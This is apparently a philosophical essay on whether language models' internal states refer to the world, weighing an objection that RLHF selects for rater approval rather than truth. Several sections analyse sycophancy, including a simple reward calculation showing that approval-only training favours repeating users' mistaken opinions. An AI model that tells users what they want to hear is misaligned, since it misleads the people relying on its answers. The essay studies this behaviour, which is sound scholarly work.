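Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that language models meet the first condition indirectly, because people who live in the world wrote the text that models learn from. For the second condition, the two philosophers rely mainly on fine-tuning, the training that follows pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. In their example, judges compare pairs of answers and always prefer the more truthful one, and training makes such answers more likely. Training therefore strengthens internal states that carry information about the world, because they help produce those answers. On this account, the states can refer to the world even if the model makes mistakes, since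 reference depends on what the states are for and not on how often they succeed. Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that the model understands anything.

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, finds it odd that fine-tuning should make this difference when pre-training is most of what makes models impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how good an answer is and what it refers to are separate matters. A simple animal can have states that are about the world even though a complex machine might have none.

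They also argue, more tentatively, that pre-training can be enough in limited domains. Researchers trained a model only to predict moves in the board game Othello and found internal states that encoded the board. When they altered these states as if a piece had changed sides, the model predicted moves that fit the altered board.

### The approval objection in five steps

The judges in that example care only about truth, and real raters do not. No single author states the approval objection in exactly this form, but it combines claims that several have made:

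1. What a trained state is about depends on what training selected it for.
2. Training on human feedback selects for answers that raters approve of.
3. Raters approve of what they believe or like, whether or not it is true.
4. So this training selects states for predicting approval, not for carrying information about the world.
5. So those states are about people's beliefs and preferences, not about the things that the words name.

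*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* comes closest to this conclusion, arguing that fine-tuning redirects a model's representations towards human beliefs. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) holds that models can access truths only through the people who supply text and ratings, and that these people can easily distort those truths. Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, argues that models represent a class of appropriate language defined by their makers, rather than the world directly.

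*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) rejects the fourth step. It argues that RLHF weeds out false answers because they are false, whereas pre-training would never penalize a likely continuation for being untrue. Suppose that Poland moved its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and few people heard about it. A model that still answered "Warsaw" would correctly predict what people write but would name the wrong capital. On this view, RLHF gives the model the task of naming the actual capital.

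However, the same example can also be used against this view. Raters who had missed the news would go on rewarding "Warsaw". Whenever raters are mistaken, the reward follows their beliefs, so those beliefs predict it better than the facts do. Teleosemantic theories say that a frog snapping at a black speck is after flies, because flies fed its ancestors and other specks did not. Unlike the raters' reward, that nourishment did not depend on anyone's opinion about flies.

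If a state is about whatever best explains its selection, the objection has a point. But a state that tracks what raters believe about Warsaw still concerns Warsaw, even if the model's answer amounts to "people think Warsaw is the capital". To show that the word "Warsaw" does not refer, the objector needs the stronger claim that the model tracks only which strings of letters people approve of.

*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* proposes an experiment that could help settle this. Researchers could alter a model's internal states to match either countries' real capitals or the cities that appear most often with those countries in text, and see which change improves its answers more. For example, "Australia" probably appears with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra", its capital. They could extend the experiment to the approval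 objection by including facts that raters commonly get wrong.

### Children learn from people too

The reply is that the objection's reasoning seems to apply to children too. Parents' approval also depends on what they believe, yet a child who has learned from them that whales are fish still refers to whales when she says "whale". So either the objection is flawed, or children differ from models in some way that makes it apply only to models.

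A defender of the objection might say that children are vigilant and filter what other people tell them, while a model in training is shaped by whatever reward it gets. Neither Coelho Mollo and Millière nor Cojocariu discusses the experiments on selective trust, so the assessment of this reply below is this report's own except where it cites a source.

Researchers have used reinforcement learning to model how children learn grammar. Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi (2026), in *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?*, trained small models on speech addressed to children, then rewarded them using reward models that imitated four kinds of caregiver feedback. Feedback based on the caregiver's emotional response did not make the models more grammatical. Structural alignment, in which the form of the caregiver's speech matches the child's, helped most. *Modeling Children's Grammar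 Learning via Caregiver Feedback in Natural Conversations* also reports gains from rewards based on caregivers' requests for clarification. These experiments suggest that warmth alone does little to teach grammar, but the models saw only text, so the results provide little evidence about how a child connects the word "spoon" with spoons.

### Believing someone and being rewarded by someone

The rejoinder compares two different processes. A child who hears the accurate woman say "gobi" can treat the statement as evidence, and she can also reject it. A model in RLHF receives no statement to accept or reject. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, when the model gives answer *y* to request *x*, its parameters θ change by

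$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\,r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

Here *r* is the reward, α sets the size of the change, and the last term is the direction of change that makes the answer more likely. The formula has no term for the model's opinion of the rater. Even if the model could explain why the rater was wrong, a high reward would still make the answer more likely.

Approval can change children in a similar way, as when babies babble more because their mothers respond. Models can also weigh informants by their track records when a prompt includes those records. A fair comparison is between a child and a model that are both judging informants or both receiving rewards.

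Reward can teach selective trust. Zhou and colleagues found that small models became better at estimating which other agents were reliable as reinforcement learning went on. When the researchers reversed the reliability information, performance fell sharply, by more than 40% for Gemini 3 Flash, so the models using their method evidently relied on that information.

Developers can also be vigilant on the model's behalf. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for raters: extending the developers' own judgments to new cases, providing evidence about facts, and having the authority to decide how the model should behave. Developers who want evidence about facts should choose raters who know the subject and ask them whether an answer is true. If developers only ask which answer raters prefer, they may be giving raters authority instead.

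The third step of the objection is therefore stronger for some kinds of feedback than for others. If three raters are each right 80% of the time and make their errors independently, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. If all three share a misconception, a majority vote will not correct it. Choosing good raters, like choosing good teachers for a child, makes the learner's beliefs more accurate without requiring the learner to be vigilant.

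### Vigilance comes after the first words

A child can notice that a woman is wrong to call a spoon a duck only if the child already knows what a spoon is. Suppose the child's word "spoon" referred to spoons only because she had checked that the person who taught it to her was accurate. She would have needed other words to make that check, and still earlier words to check whoever taught her those. She could not have checked her first word this way, because she had no earlier words to use.

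Infants react to misnaming well before they can choose between informants, so some alertness to errors in what people say starts early. But an infant who is surprised to hear a ball called a shoe must already connect at least one of those words with something. Her surprise can't have created that connection, though it might keep bad examples from weakening it.

Perception and shared attention are better candidates than selective trust for answering this objection. According to Nautilus, attending to other people helps children ignore many accidental links between words and their surroundings. In McCune's account of early language, summarised in *On the Computational Modeling of Meaning* (2023), children are first sensitive to expressive sounds and movements, then recognise these as communication, and then begin to refer to objects and learn their names. None of this requires comparing speakers.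 For example, a child can see the spoon that her father looks at, picks up and names.

A stronger rejoinder would therefore appeal to contact with the world instead of vigilance, and this is close to what Cojocariu argues. A child learning "hot" can learn from being burned. A frog that snaps at shadows goes hungry, so its own contact with the world determines whether its responses survive. A model's responses survive if they satisfy raters, and only the raters have had that contact. Their ratings pass on their judgment of a text but not the experience behind it. Cojocariu also holds that a learner must encounter things first, then attach words to them, and only then use those words to talk about things in general. On this view, models begin with the relations between words, and skill with these cannot make up for the missing encounters.

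Cojocariu imagines settlers on Mars who bring a model trained on Earth. The settlers soon use "outside" differently, because there is no air to breathe there. The model keeps recommending that people step outside for fresh air until someone trains it on text from Mars.

This shows that the model is out of date. It shows less clearly that the model's words fail to refer, because the advice is dangerous only if "outside" means outside. Cojocariu could answer that the settlers supply this meaning when they read the advice.

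The comparison with uranium is also weaker than it seems. An adult who has only heard about uranium can already use "metal" and "heavy" for things she has handled, while a model trained only on text has no such words to build on. In a later summary of *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that depending completely on other people's contact with the world is a substantial difference from the biological case, but they don't accept that it prevents reference.

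The disagreement would remain even if a model had a camera. *Are language models rational?* (2024) suggests that images can make a model's internal states responsive to the truth, much as perception does for people. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that images alone are not enough, and point to newer robots whose training strengthens internal states that help them act successfully. Cojocariu also thinks that images are not enough, but requires a history of encounters that matter to the learner, as a burn matters to a child. A robot that learned from its own failures would meet Coelho Mollo and Millière's requirement, but perhaps not Cojocariu's.

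### A flatterer's words still refer

Sycophancy alone can't be evidence that a model's words fail to refer, because calling an answer sycophantic assumes that it refers to something. A courtier who tells the king that his dreadful poem is a masterpiece says something false about the poem, which he could not do without referring to it. Likewise, when a model tells a mistaken user that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the answer is false only because "Sydney" refers to Sydney.

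A sycophantic answer looks more like a failure of honest assertion, but a model may not be able to assert anything. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, argue that to make assertions, a system must produce outputs whose function is to describe, and those it interacts with must be able to sanction it. Models fine-tuned for correctness may meet the first requirement, but they fail the second. On this account, a sycophantic model makes no assertion, so it can't make a dishonest one. Its answer is still bad if it fails to do what correct answers are for.

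The courtier also has intentions, which some critics consider essential to meaning. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* sets out the argument that the same expression can mean different things, so a speaker's intentions must settle which meaning applies. "Duck", for example, can be the name of a bird or an instruction to lower your head. If models have no intentions, their words have no meaning of their own, and replacing flattering feedback with truthful feedback wouldn't change that.

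Wolfgang Stegemann, commenting on Coelho Mollo and Millière's summary of *The Vector Grounding Problem*, objects that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept this, because they make no claim about understanding. Stegemann's deeper objection is that causes and selection can never explain how anything comes to be about something else. Coelho Mollo and Millière rely on a family of theories according to which causes and selection can explain this, and a reader who rejects those theories will find little in their argument to change her mind.

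Other philosophers think that a model's words can refer to things regardless of what raters reward. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Bibliotechnism, the Novel Reference Problem, and the Attitudes of LLMs*, defend the view that even novel text from a model can inherit meaning from human text. They find the case harder when a model invents a new name for a new thing. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* traces the meaning of a model's words to the intentions behind its design. On either view, "Sydney" can refer to Sydney in a sycophantic answer as well as in an honest one. But the meaning would come from people, and Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether a model's states can be about the world without anyone interpreting them.

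### If approval were the only thing selected for

In practice, models learn from text before they learn from raters, and reward models usually favour correcting a mistaken user. But suppose that training consisted only of approval. Raters want agreement on a share *w* of prompts and the correct answer on the rest, and users are right a share *u* of the time. A model earns one point whenever it gives raters what they want. Always answering correctly then earns more than always repeating the user's opinion by an average of

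$$(1-2w)(1-u)$$

The table shows the average reward per prompt for three strategies when users are right half the time.

| Prompts where raters want agreement | Always repeat the user | Always answer correctly | Give what raters want |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 35% | 0.68 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

In the middle row, the best strategy is sycophantic on about a third of prompts, but it still requires the correct answer on the others. Training would therefore favour states that carry information about the world, even while making the model more sycophantic. "Correct" here can only mean what raters think is correct, so their shared mistakes remain a problem.

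If raters always reward agreement, a model could earn full reward by copying whatever the user writes after "I think the answer is". Training would not select for an internal state that carried information about Australia. If the model's "Sydney" referred to the city at all, it would do so only because the user's word did. The approval objection is therefore correct in this case. Copying would also earn full reward if users were never wrong, because approval and truth would then never conflict.

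Even then, raters might not be the only people who affect what an answer is about. In *Teleosemantics*, the philosopher David Papineau discusses monkeys that run into trees at one alarm call and look up at another. On his account, what a call represents depends on the circumstances in which the listeners' response would help them survive. Similarly, a traveller who books a flight to Canberra because a model called it the capital needs the answer to be true, while a user who only enjoys being agreed with does not. But Papineau's account would still tie the answer's content to people, because the content would depend on what they do with the answer.

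Coelho Mollo and Millière accept a further consequence of a theory based on selection. They imagine two models with identical parameters. One was pre-trained and then fine-tuned, while the other reached the same parameters through pre-training alone, by an extraordinary coincidence. They conclude that any states that refer because of fine-tuning do so only in the first model, although both models would give the same answers. By the same reasoning, a model trained only on flattery could happen to match a truthfully trained one in every parameter and still refer to less. Anyone who finds this incredible has a reason to reject the first step of the approval objection. The argument that fine-tuning for accuracy creates reference relies on the same step, so they have a reason to reject that argument too.
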